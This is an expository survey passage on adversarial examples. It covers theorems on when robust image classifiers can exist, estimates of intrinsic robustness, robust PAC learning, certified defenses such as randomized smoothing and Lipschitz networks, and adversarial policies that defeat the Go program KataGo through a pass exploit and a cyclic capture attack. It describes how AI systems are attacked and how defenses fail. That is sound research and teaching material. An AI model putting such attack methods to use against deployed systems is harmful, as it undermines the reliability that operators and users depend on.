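Shafahi and colleagues name several ways a real problem might escape their theorems, the most important being high density. Photographs might lie on a thin surface within the cube, as a sheet of paper lies in a room. Their peak density would then be infinite, and the bound would guarantee nothing. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to every image gives the surface some thickness, so the theorem can be applied to the noisy images. But with less noise, the density stays higher, and the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only for larger changes to the image.

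*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its probability in a very small volume. The classes must also be far enough apart, so this concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists.

Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to let the classifier label only a small part of the cube and answer "don't know" everywhere else. An attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region, which would make the classifier less useful but would not produce a wrong label. This could be a large improvement for a content filter that sends doubtful images to a person.

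A designer could also reduce the number of dimensions by compressing images before classification. Shafahi and colleagues thought this might help if it reduced accuracy only slightly and did not raise the density much. JPEG compression is one such method, but the adaptive attacks of 2018 defeated the networks that relied on it.

Finally, adversarial examples might exist but take too much computation to find. The theorems prove that they exist but give no method for finding them. Obfuscated gradients made the search harder, but attackers overcame them with modest effort. A defense whose adversarial examples were as hard to find as a cipher's key would be secure in practice, even if every image had one nearby.

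The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere result alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) extends the method, using isoperimetric inequalities to prove that image networks with random parameters have adversarial examples.

Shafahi and colleagues end their paper by calling the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed". They argue that every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but that the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change to the input. They add that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images, though they suspect that the limits for complex images may be much worse than people expect.

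## Whether real images meet the theorems' assumptions

Researchers have tested the theorems' assumptions on samples of real images. Shafahi and colleagues ran one such test themselves to find out whether high-resolution images are harder to defend simply because they have more dimensions.

### Digits with extra pixels

They started from MNIST, the standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, and replaced every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, an image has four times as many dimensions but shows the same picture.

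Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging the digits by turning each pixel into a b × b block leaves the fundamental limit on robustness unchanged. If every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable on some share of images to changes of ℓ2 length ε, then every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable on the same share to changes of length bε, and the reverse also holds. The enlarged images are also b times as long, so the attacker gains nothing. A robust classifier for the small digits can be made into an equally robust one for the large digits by averaging each block before classifying, because averaging shortens any change by a factor of at least b. The cube theorem is consistent with this result, since the peak density of the enlarged classes rises by just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

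Ordinary networks still became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, so the cause was their training rather than the data. For adversarially trained networks, the change needed to fool them doubled when the images doubled in width, as the limit predicts. This led Shafahi and colleagues to suspect that these networks were close to the limit.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes and almost the same number of dimensions (3,136 and 3,072), but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attributed the difference to the greater variety of photographs, which should make their classes less dense. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared particular networks, while the theorems concern the best possible classifier.

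### Searching for errors that expand slowly

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tried to estimate the limit itself. They defined a dataset's intrinsic robustness as the highest robust accuracy that any classifier with a clean error of at least α can achieve. The limit covers only classifiers that make some errors because they used the error-region definition of an attack.

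Write E for the region that a classifier gets wrong, E_ε for that region expanded by ε, and P for the share of images that a region contains. Then:

intrinsic robustness = 1 − min P(E_ε) over all regions E with P(E) ≥ α

One region that grows little when expanded is enough to show that a dataset is not concentrated. If a region contains 5% of the images and its expansion contains only 10%, a robust accuracy of 90% is possible on that dataset.

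The search for such a region has to use a finite sample of images, which can make the results misleading if the region's shape is very flexible. A region could wind between the sampled images so that its expansion missed them but covered most new ones. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a large gap between results on sampled and new images when they let a neural network define the region. They settled on simple shapes, for which they could control this gap. For ℓ∞ changes, their algorithm finds the densest clusters of training images, draws boxes around them and treats everything outside the boxes as the error region. They proved that the best region of this type approaches the true optimum as the numbers of boxes and images grow together, but their algorithm does not always find that region.

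On CIFAR-10, they found a region that contained 5.9% of the test images, and 18.1% once expanded by a budget of 8/255, so the data allow a robust accuracy of about 82%. For a fairer comparison with the network of Mądry and colleagues, they also looked for a region containing about as many images as that network misclassifies without an attack. The estimate fell to 71%, still far above the network's 47%.

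*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces, which expand least under a Gaussian distribution and also make the calculation exact. A half-space contains the images whose weighted sum of pixel values is above a threshold. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift that sum by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the expanded region is another half-space, whose images are easy to count. The algorithm searches for weights that make the sum vary widely from image to image compared with how far an attacker can shift it.

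Suppose, for example, that the error region is the darkest 5% of images, ranked by average brightness. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels can lower an image's average by at most 8 levels, so the only other images at risk are those no more than 8 levels above the cutoff.

Prescott and colleagues checked the method on points from a 784-dimensional Gaussian, where the smallest possible expansion is known. With ℓ∞ changes of one standard deviation, a region containing 5% of the points must expand to at least 25.95%. Their method found a region that expanded to 26.4%, while the older method's best region expanded to 89.8%. The improvement was also large on CIFAR-10. The table gives the robust accuracy each method showed to be possible with a clean error of 5% to 6%.

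| ℓ∞ budget | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 4/255 | 86.3% | 94.3% |
| 8/255 | 81.9% | 93.7% |
| 16/255 | 71.2% | 92.7% |

With a clean error of 5%, no classifier could exceed 95%, so at these budgets the expansion of errors costs almost nothing.

Any region a search finds gives a lower bound on the limit on robustness, and a better search can only raise that bound. In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues searched MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and found a region that expanded to cover 8.3% of images. Attackers could fool the network of Mądry and colleagues on 10.7%, so they concluded that the network was close to the intrinsic limit. Prescott and colleagues then found a region that expanded to only 1.75%, which showed that the limit was higher than the earlier search had suggested.

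### Limits that ignore the labels

The half-space estimate rules out one explanation for the weakness of current networks on CIFAR-10, namely that any set of errors must expand to cover most images. But it shows only that a suitable error region exists. A classifier with that error region would give the true label everywhere outside it and a wrong label inside it, so building one would require already having a perfect classifier. Both groups of researchers acknowledge that learning a classifier with such an error region might be much harder, or infeasible.

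In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) also criticized the estimate because it does not depend on the images' labels. Randomly relabeling every CIFAR-10 image would make the task impossible to learn but leave its estimated intrinsic robustness at 93.7%.

They illustrated the problem with two overlapping Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The error region that takes in the fewest new points when expanded lies on the side of one cluster farthest from the other class. Those points are the easiest to classify, so a reasonably accurate classifier would not make its mistakes there. Real classifiers make mistakes near the border between the classes, where the expanded region takes in many more points.

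Zhang and Evans therefore restricted the search to regions containing ambiguous images. They used a dataset called CIFAR-10H, in which many people had labeled each of the 10,000 test images, and scored each image by:

label uncertainty = 1 − (share of people choosing the official label) + (share choosing the most popular other label)

If 60% of people say "cat", 40% say "dog" and the official label is "cat", the score is 0.8. A score of 0 means that everyone agrees with the label, and 2 means that everyone agrees on a different one. The average score was below 0.1 for all the test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that leading robust networks got wrong.

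Zhang and Evans then required the error region to have an average score of at least 0.17. For classifiers with at least 8% clean error, the estimate at 8/255 was about 82%, compared with 90% when they ignored labels. It matches the 82% from 2019 only by coincidence. The best network at the time had 66% robust accuracy, and the best now has about 74%.

The evidence does not support 82% as a firm ceiling, though Zhang and Evans describe it as the most one can hope for. Their search was a heuristic, so a better one might raise the figure, as a search using half-spaces had raised an earlier estimate. They also based the threshold of 0.17 on the mistakes of existing networks, and a future classifier might make different ones. Ambiguous test images explain little of the shortfall by themselves. When Zhang and Evans allowed one robust network to abstain on the 2% of images scored as most ambiguous,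 its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

### Classes confined to a tiny volume

All these estimates measure how errors expand. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues depends instead on how densely each class is packed, and *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* gives a formula for how dense at least one class must be if a robust classifier exists. Suppose that the data lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions and that a classifier's error under ℓ2 changes of up to ε is at most δ. Then for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ lies in a set whose volume is at most:

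C · exp(−nε)

Here C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. The proof shrinks this region by ε, because an image is safe only if it lies more than ε inside the border. In high dimensions, this leaves almost none of the region's volume. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions from 1 to 0.9 leaves about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of its volume, and no other shape of the same volume keeps more when a layer of the same thickness is removed. If most of the images in a class are safe, those images must lie in the volume that remains.

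The paper also gives a separation condition that guarantees a robust classifier exists. Suppose each class lies almost entirely in its own set, and almost none of it lies within 2ε of another class's set. Then a classifier that assigns every point within ε of a set to that set's class is robust except on the small share of points that break these conditions.

An example on the sphere shows how a data distribution can escape the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. One class occupies a small cap around a pole, and its density rises without limit toward the pole. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The theorem gives no guarantee for the first class, because its peak density is infinite. A flat cut slightly outside the cap separates the classes robustly, since in high dimensions almost no points of the second class lie near the cap. This is again an existence proof and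 gives no general method for finding the sets.

### Higher resolution, denser classes and easier attacks

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured whether real classes occupy such small volumes. They used three datasets: photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes, and pictures from ten AI image generators, to be sorted by generator. They made the low-resolution versions by shrinking large originals, so their high-resolution images contain real additional detail, unlike the enlarged digits.

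For each class, they drew a box around its images, with sides aligned to the main directions in which the images vary. They wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of dimensions. A λ of 0 means the box is as large as the cube, and a larger λ means a smaller box. The table gives the average over the classes in each dataset.

| Dataset | 32 × 32 pixels | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
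|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| AI-generated pictures | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

A λ of 0.80 does not sound extreme. It corresponds to a box whose sides are typically about 0.45 long in a cube with sides of 1. But a color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so the box's volume is:

exp(−0.80 × 3,072) ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷

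All of the class's probability lies in that volume, so its peak density U is at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷. The cube theorem then gives no guarantee unless ε is at least about 28, half the cube's diameter. Spread evenly, a change that large would alter each pixel value by about half its range.

The boxes are rough estimates. The calculation needs more images per class than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues generated at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. Some classes had only 300 originals, and a box around those and their altered copies may be much smaller than the true class. But even if the error were very large, the theorem would still guarantee nothing at ε = 1, because a guarantee requires the sides of the box to average more than 99.8% of the length of the cube's.

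Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, one for every combination of four designs, four training methods or defenses, four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and the three datasets. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network, the change needed fell between the lowest and highest resolutions by a factor of about 6 on food and more than 20 on the AI-generated pictures. If dense classes were enough for robustness, high-resolution images should instead have been the easiest to defend.

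Attacks got easier only in this per-pixel sense. A 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64 × 64 one, so the total ℓ2 length of the change rose, by a factor of about 2.7 on the food images. For comparison, the limit for the enlarged digits rises in proportion to the image's width, which would mean a factor of 6.25 for the same increase in size.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the growing vulnerability comes from the data or the design of the networks. The averaging argument for the enlarged digits suggests that it comes from the design. A designer could shrink each large image by averaging blocks of pixels and pass the result to a network trained on small images. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this system would be at least as robust per pixel as the small network, though it would lose any clean accuracy that the extra detail provides.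 The high-resolution data therefore allow more robustness than the high-resolution networks achieved.

### Learning a robust classifier from examples

Even if a robust classifier exists, a learner might need an impossible number of examples to find one. Learning theorists study such questions in a framework called PAC (probably approximately correct) learning. The learner is given random labeled examples and a fixed class of classifiers, such as all networks of a given design, and must produce a classifier that is, with high probability, nearly as good as the best in the class. The number of examples required depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, if the VC dimension is finite, the learner can succeed by choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors.

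The robust version of this recipe is to choose the classifier that an attacker can fool on the fewest training examples, an idealized form of adversarial training. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this rule can fail even when the VC dimension is 1. In their basic construction, every classifier labels a set of points correctly but errs on inputs near some of them, and no two classifiers err on the same input. The learner can pick a classifier that makes no errors near the training points, but those points give no information about its errors near other points. By combining such constructions, they obtained a single class for which no number of examples is always enough.

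The failure affects only "proper" learners, which must choose a classifier from the original class. In the basic construction, a majority vote among three different classifiers has no flaws, because at most one of them is wrong at any point. Montasser and colleagues proved that an "improper" learner, which may combine classifiers in this way, can succeed for every class with a finite VC dimension, whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make. However, the number of training examples their guarantee requires could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

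Two papers in 2026 removed this exponential cost. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, used bagging, a technique from the 1990s in which the learner trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently reached the same result when the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, and a sharper one when it does not. In the first case, up to a constant factor, the number of examples needed is:

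(d + log(1/δ)) / r

Here d is the VC dimension, r is the target robust error, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, r becomes the permitted excess over the best classifier's robust error, and r² replaces r in the formula. Both formulas match those for ordinary learning, so in the worst case robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor.

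Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner trains a classifier on every possible subset of the examples and takes a vote among them. If an attacker could fool the vote near an example when the learner left that example out, at least half of the classifiers trained without it would be wrong at one nearby point, while every classifier trained with it would be right there. Each such example therefore affects the pattern of errors, and a class with VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of patterns. Hanneke and Shaeiri counted these patterns to show that there are at most 60d such examples, however large the training set is.

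These theorems concern the number of examples, not the amount of computation. They assume that the learner can find the classifier with the lowest robust training error, which adversarial training only approximates. The learner could sample subsets of the examples instead of using every subset, but Montasser proved that the number of training runs can still grow exponentially with the VC dimension. For some classes, any learner that relies on such runs requires at least that many, even with unlimited data, but for many natural classes the number is much smaller.

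The learner must also know in advance which changes the attacker can make, and the test images must come from the same distribution as the training images. The guarantee covers the worst case over all distributions, so on a particular task robust learning can still need many more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues cite a problem with two Gaussian classes in which ordinary learning needs a fixed number of examples, while robust learning needs a number that grows roughly with the square root of the dimension. The VC dimension of a large network can be in the millions, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the formula guarantees little at that scale.

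The theorems guarantee robust accuracy only relative to the best classifier in the chosen class. If every network of a given design can be fooled on at least 20% of images, the robust accuracy they guarantee is at most about 80%, and they don't show whether a better design exists.

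## Randomized smoothing, a defense with a proof and a proven limit

A designer can try to prove that a particular classifier resists attack on a particular image, even without knowing how much robustness photographs allow. Early methods analyzed the network itself, and none could handle a network large enough for ImageNet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used randomized smoothing, which does not require analyzing the network. Two earlier groups had proved weaker guarantees for this technique, and Cohen and colleagues proved the strongest possible one.

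### How smoothing certifies an answer

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier, called the base classifier. To classify an image, it makes many copies, adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs the base classifier on all of them. The most common answer is the smoothed classifier's answer. At σ = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 28. Because the noise is this heavy, Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images.

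Suppose that the base classifier gives the most common answer with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. No change of ℓ2 length less than R can then alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −2.33, so R is about 1.16, more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10.

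The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. The designer knows only that the base classifier answers A on a share p₁ of the noisy copies. When an attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the smoothed answer changes only if A's share falls below half. Since the base classifier could be anything, the proof looks for the one whose A share would fall fastest. For Gaussian noise, this is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. To give A a share of p₁ before the attack, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p₁) from the image. After the attack, A's share is:

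Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

In the example, a move of 0.5 reduces A's share from 99% to 91%, a move of 1 reduces it to 63%, and a move of 1.16 to half. With any other base classifier that has the same p₁, A's share stays at least as high after the same move. The flat-boundary classifier also shows that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

In 2018, an attack that averaged over the defense's random choices defeated random resizing and padding. The same averaging does not help against a smoothing certificate, because the proof covers every change to the input within the certified radius, however the attacker finds it.

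Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to identify the most common answer and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability. This procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Certifying each ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, and they certified only 500. Classifying an image without a certificate needed far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 images in the usual ImageNet test would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

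On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. With σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was 57% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was 37%. More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the image.

### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees for other distances. The most important of these distances was ℓ∞, which the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark uses.

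An ℓ2 certificate implies an ℓ∞ one. An attacker who changes each of an image's d numbers by at most ε moves the image an ℓ2 distance of at most ε√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius of R covers every ℓ∞ change up to R/√d. The table converts the example's radius of 1.16 this way.

| Images | Numbers per image | Certified ℓ∞ radius | In pixel levels out of 255 | Usual budget in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
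| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.021 | 5.3 | 8 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.003 | 0.8 | 4 |

In February 2020 three groups posted proofs that noise designed for ℓ∞ cannot do much better than this conversion in high dimensions, even though the conversion looks wasteful. An attacker reaches a distance of ε√d only by changing every number by the full amount.

The simplest proof is by Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. They assumed that the noise is independent and identically distributed across the numbers in an image, and considered a base classifier that adds up all the numbers and compares the total with a threshold. Random noise mostly cancels in a sum, so the total's standard deviation is only σ√d, or about 28 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The attacker can change every number by ε in the same direction,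 which shifts the total by εd. If the noise is Gaussian and p₁ is 0.99, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations away, or about 64. The attacker reaches it with ε = 64/3,072, or 0.021. This is exactly the converted radius, so the conversion doesn't underestimate the radius that can be certified with Gaussian noise.

Changing the shape of the noise helps little, because the sum of many independent draws is close to normal whatever distribution they come from. At the probabilities in the example, the bound Kumar and colleagues proved is about three times the Gaussian radius. Uniform noise is much worse, with a radius that shrinks as 1/d instead of 1/√d.

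Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence. If a permitted change detectably shifts the distribution of noisy copies, some base classifier will respond to the shift. The noise must be wide enough to hide every permitted change, including the many changes of length close to ε√d that point in unrelated directions. To certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixel values. Blum and colleagues concluded that in high enough dimensions the noise will overwhelm the information in the image.

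*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves the most general limit, which covers even schemes that choose different noise for each image. If a scheme keeps distant inputs distinguishable and uses only the probability of the correct answer, its certified ℓ∞ radius shrinks with the input dimension d at least as fast as 1/√d, up to a constant factor. Gaussian noise achieves this rate, so no other such scheme can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

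### How much the limit matters for real images

These theorems describe how the radius changes as the dimension grows, and they can be weak at any particular dimension. On CIFAR-10, three times the Gaussian radius is 0.064, above the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The theorem of Blum and colleagues is even weaker there. If a scheme must certify that budget whenever the top class leads the runner-up by half the votes, the constants in their proof imply that the noise needs an average standard deviation of only about 0.09, less than Cohen and colleagues used. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimize those constants.

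Even plain Gaussian smoothing can certify some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. That budget corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, which at σ = 0.5 requires the base classifier to classify about 99.975% of noisy copies correctly. On ImageNet, a budget of 4/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Certifying that radius at σ = 1 would take more than ten billion noisy copies of each photograph, even if the base classifier classified every copy correctly.

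Much stronger noise on large images would avoid this, and Cohen and colleagues pointed out that such images can tolerate it. Suppose a 224 × 224 photograph is a 32 × 32 one enlarged sevenfold. Averaging each 7 × 7 block reduces the noise by a factor of seven, so σ = 3.5 does no more harm than σ = 0.5 did to the small picture. The certified ℓ2 radius rises to 8.1, and the ℓ∞ radius is again 0.021.

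Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels wide to 48 and 64, raised σ in proportion, and found similar certified accuracy at all three sizes. They took the result as support for their theorem because the noise had to grow with the image. But it also shows that larger noise need not obscure the image when neighboring pixels carry the same information.

The general theorem does not exclude this case, because it assumes that a useful scheme keeps any two inputs at a distance of 1 distinguishable after the noise is added. Yang and colleagues call this a very mild assumption, but under ℓ∞ two photographs are at a distance of 1 if a single pixel value differs by its full range, and an image classifier does not need to tell such a pair apart. Strong noise does destroy details that real high-resolution photographs have and enlarged ones lack, so for real photographs raising σ recovers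 only part of the lost radius.

### A barrier to a method

The smoothing theorems limit only what randomized smoothing can certify, and they require no assumptions about the data. The inevitability theorems do require certain assumptions about the data, but they cover every classifier.

The impossibility theorems do not show that smoothed classifiers are vulnerable beyond their certified radius. The base classifier in the proof by Kumar and colleagues adds up brightness, which a network trained to recognize cats is unlikely to do. The certificate must allow for such a classifier because it uses only how often the network gives each answer. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the base classifier. One existing method did so and certified larger radii, but it was 100 times slower. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the number of dimensions first, and *Projected Randomized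 Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) did this by adding the noise in a lower-dimensional space.

A designer can also certify a network without smoothing, by limiting how fast its output can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance t never changes the output by more than L·t. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks built this way, explains that if an L-Lipschitz network scores the top class M above the runner-up, no input change of ℓ2 length up to M/(√2·L) can alter the answer. Computing this radius takes a single run of the network and no sampling, so it doesn't depend on a random estimate that could be wrong.

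The Lipschitz constant L has to be small and known in advance. In one example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's top score on a CIFAR-10 image was 10.2 above the next highest, but changing the image by about 0.07 eliminated the lead. A network with a built-in Lipschitz bound was certified against any change smaller than 0.24 to the same image. Designers usually get such a bound by ensuring that no layer increases the distance between two inputs.

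The same approach works for ℓ∞, with no factor of √d. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks using a sorting operation called GroupSort can approximate any single-output function that is Lipschitz under ℓ∞. For example, the nearest-member classifier can use as its score half the difference between an image's distances to the two classes. This score is 1-Lipschitz, and if the classes are at least 2r apart in ℓ∞ distance, its absolute value is at least r on every image of either class. A GroupSort network that approximated it closely would certify almost the full radius r in any number of dimensions. Training might not find that network, but the smoothing theorems don't rule it out.

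### Denoisers, Lipschitz networks and current results

Smoothing improved mainly through better handling of noise. Denoised smoothing cleans each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier, which needs no special training. Diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise, work well as the denoiser. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes them as achieving state-of-the-art results with off-the-shelf components. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN also cleaned images with a generator, but in denoised smoothing the certificate treats the denoiser and classifier together as the base classifier. An imperfect denoiser therefore lowers the certified accuracy without invalidating the guarantee.

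For years, Lipschitz networks were too small for ImageNet. In January 2026, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson) scaled them to two billion parameters. The table compares its best results with those of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier.

| Certified classifier | Images | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
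| Lipschitz network, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| Lipschitz network, 2026 | ImageNet | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| Lipschitz network, 2026 | ImageNet | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 57% | 1 | 37% |

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, the new networks are well ahead of an earlier Lipschitz network's 14.2%, but they still trail the smoothing result from 2019. Hu and colleagues prefer Lipschitz networks anyway, because smoothing certificates have a small chance of being wrong and require running the network thousands of times per image. The CIFAR-10 results relied on synthetic training images. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so each further gain of that size needs twice as much additional data as the last.

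Smoothing did well for ℓ∞ even in the paper by Blum and colleagues that argued against it. They combined it with a form of adversarial training and certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 2/255, the highest figure in their comparison. The Lipschitz network certified 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.42, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius just under 2/255, so it does worse by this measure. As late as October 2026, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* credited the conversion from ℓ2 with state-of-the-art certified ℓ∞ robustness.

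These certified figures are for much smaller changes than 8/255, the size at which the best adversarially trained network has an uncertified robust accuracy of 73.71%.

A certificate can still fail if the software that computes it is wrong. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of one certification program for Lipschitz networks uncovered exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although there were adversarial examples within that distance. More generally, a common way of estimating the Lipschitz constant L approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. These are again failures of measurement, but developers can fix them by correcting the program, without waiting for the next attack.

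### Whether the theorem changed what researchers did

Some researchers tried to overcome the limit. The 2023 projection method was partly a response to the small radii that smoothing certifies in high dimensions. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) starts from a later bound that has a factor of 1/√d even for ℓ2 changes. The bound's other factor is roughly the length of the noise. For Gaussian noise, this length grows as σ√d and cancels the 1/√d, leaving a limit of about 5σ in any dimension.

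The 2020 theorems do not appear to have turned researchers away from smoothing. They went on improving it for ℓ2 changes, where the certified radius does not shrink with dimension at a fixed σ. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the sampling, so that certificates take less computation. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) applies the theory to attackers who tamper with training data.

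The move to Lipschitz networks is not clear evidence that researchers changed direction either. They were already working on these networks in 2017, and both Hu and colleagues and Brau and colleagues justify them by the computation and uncertainty that sampling involves, not by the dimension barrier. Hu and colleagues also consider only ℓ2. The theorems may have discouraged attempts to find better noise for ℓ∞, but this would be hard to detect because abandoned attempts seldom lead to papers.

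## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak strategies

The results on image classifiers all depend on a perturbation budget, and most assume that a change within that budget does not alter the correct label. That assumption fails for some CIFAR-10 images, which makes part of the shortfall in robust accuracy hard to interpret. Go avoids both problems because an attacker may play any legal move and the rules determine the winner.

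In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to beat KataGo.

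### Training an opponent against KataGo

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses both to explore how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that at 512 visits, KataGo's rating is over 600 points above the best human player's. On the usual rating scale, a 600-point gap means winning about 97% of games.

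KataGo learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in a similar way, with three changes:

- The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
- When the adversary's search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply.
- The adversary started against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to stronger versions and then to versions that searched more.

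The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters or compute gradients through it, so they had less access than a white-box attacker has against an image classifier.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left stones scattered in KataGo's territory, which stopped that territory from counting. KataGo passed anyway, and the adversary then passed and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. Human players would normally agree that such stray stones were dead and remove them, so some people suspected that KataGo was only following human custom. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's settings for human-style play, and that it had lost under rules it was trained on. When they barred KataGo from passing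 too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program. This adversary wins by capturing a large group of stones, so its victories do not depend on how stray stones are counted. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate.

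### A strategy that amateurs beat and experts can copy

The second adversary uses a strategy known as the cyclic attack. It sets up a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

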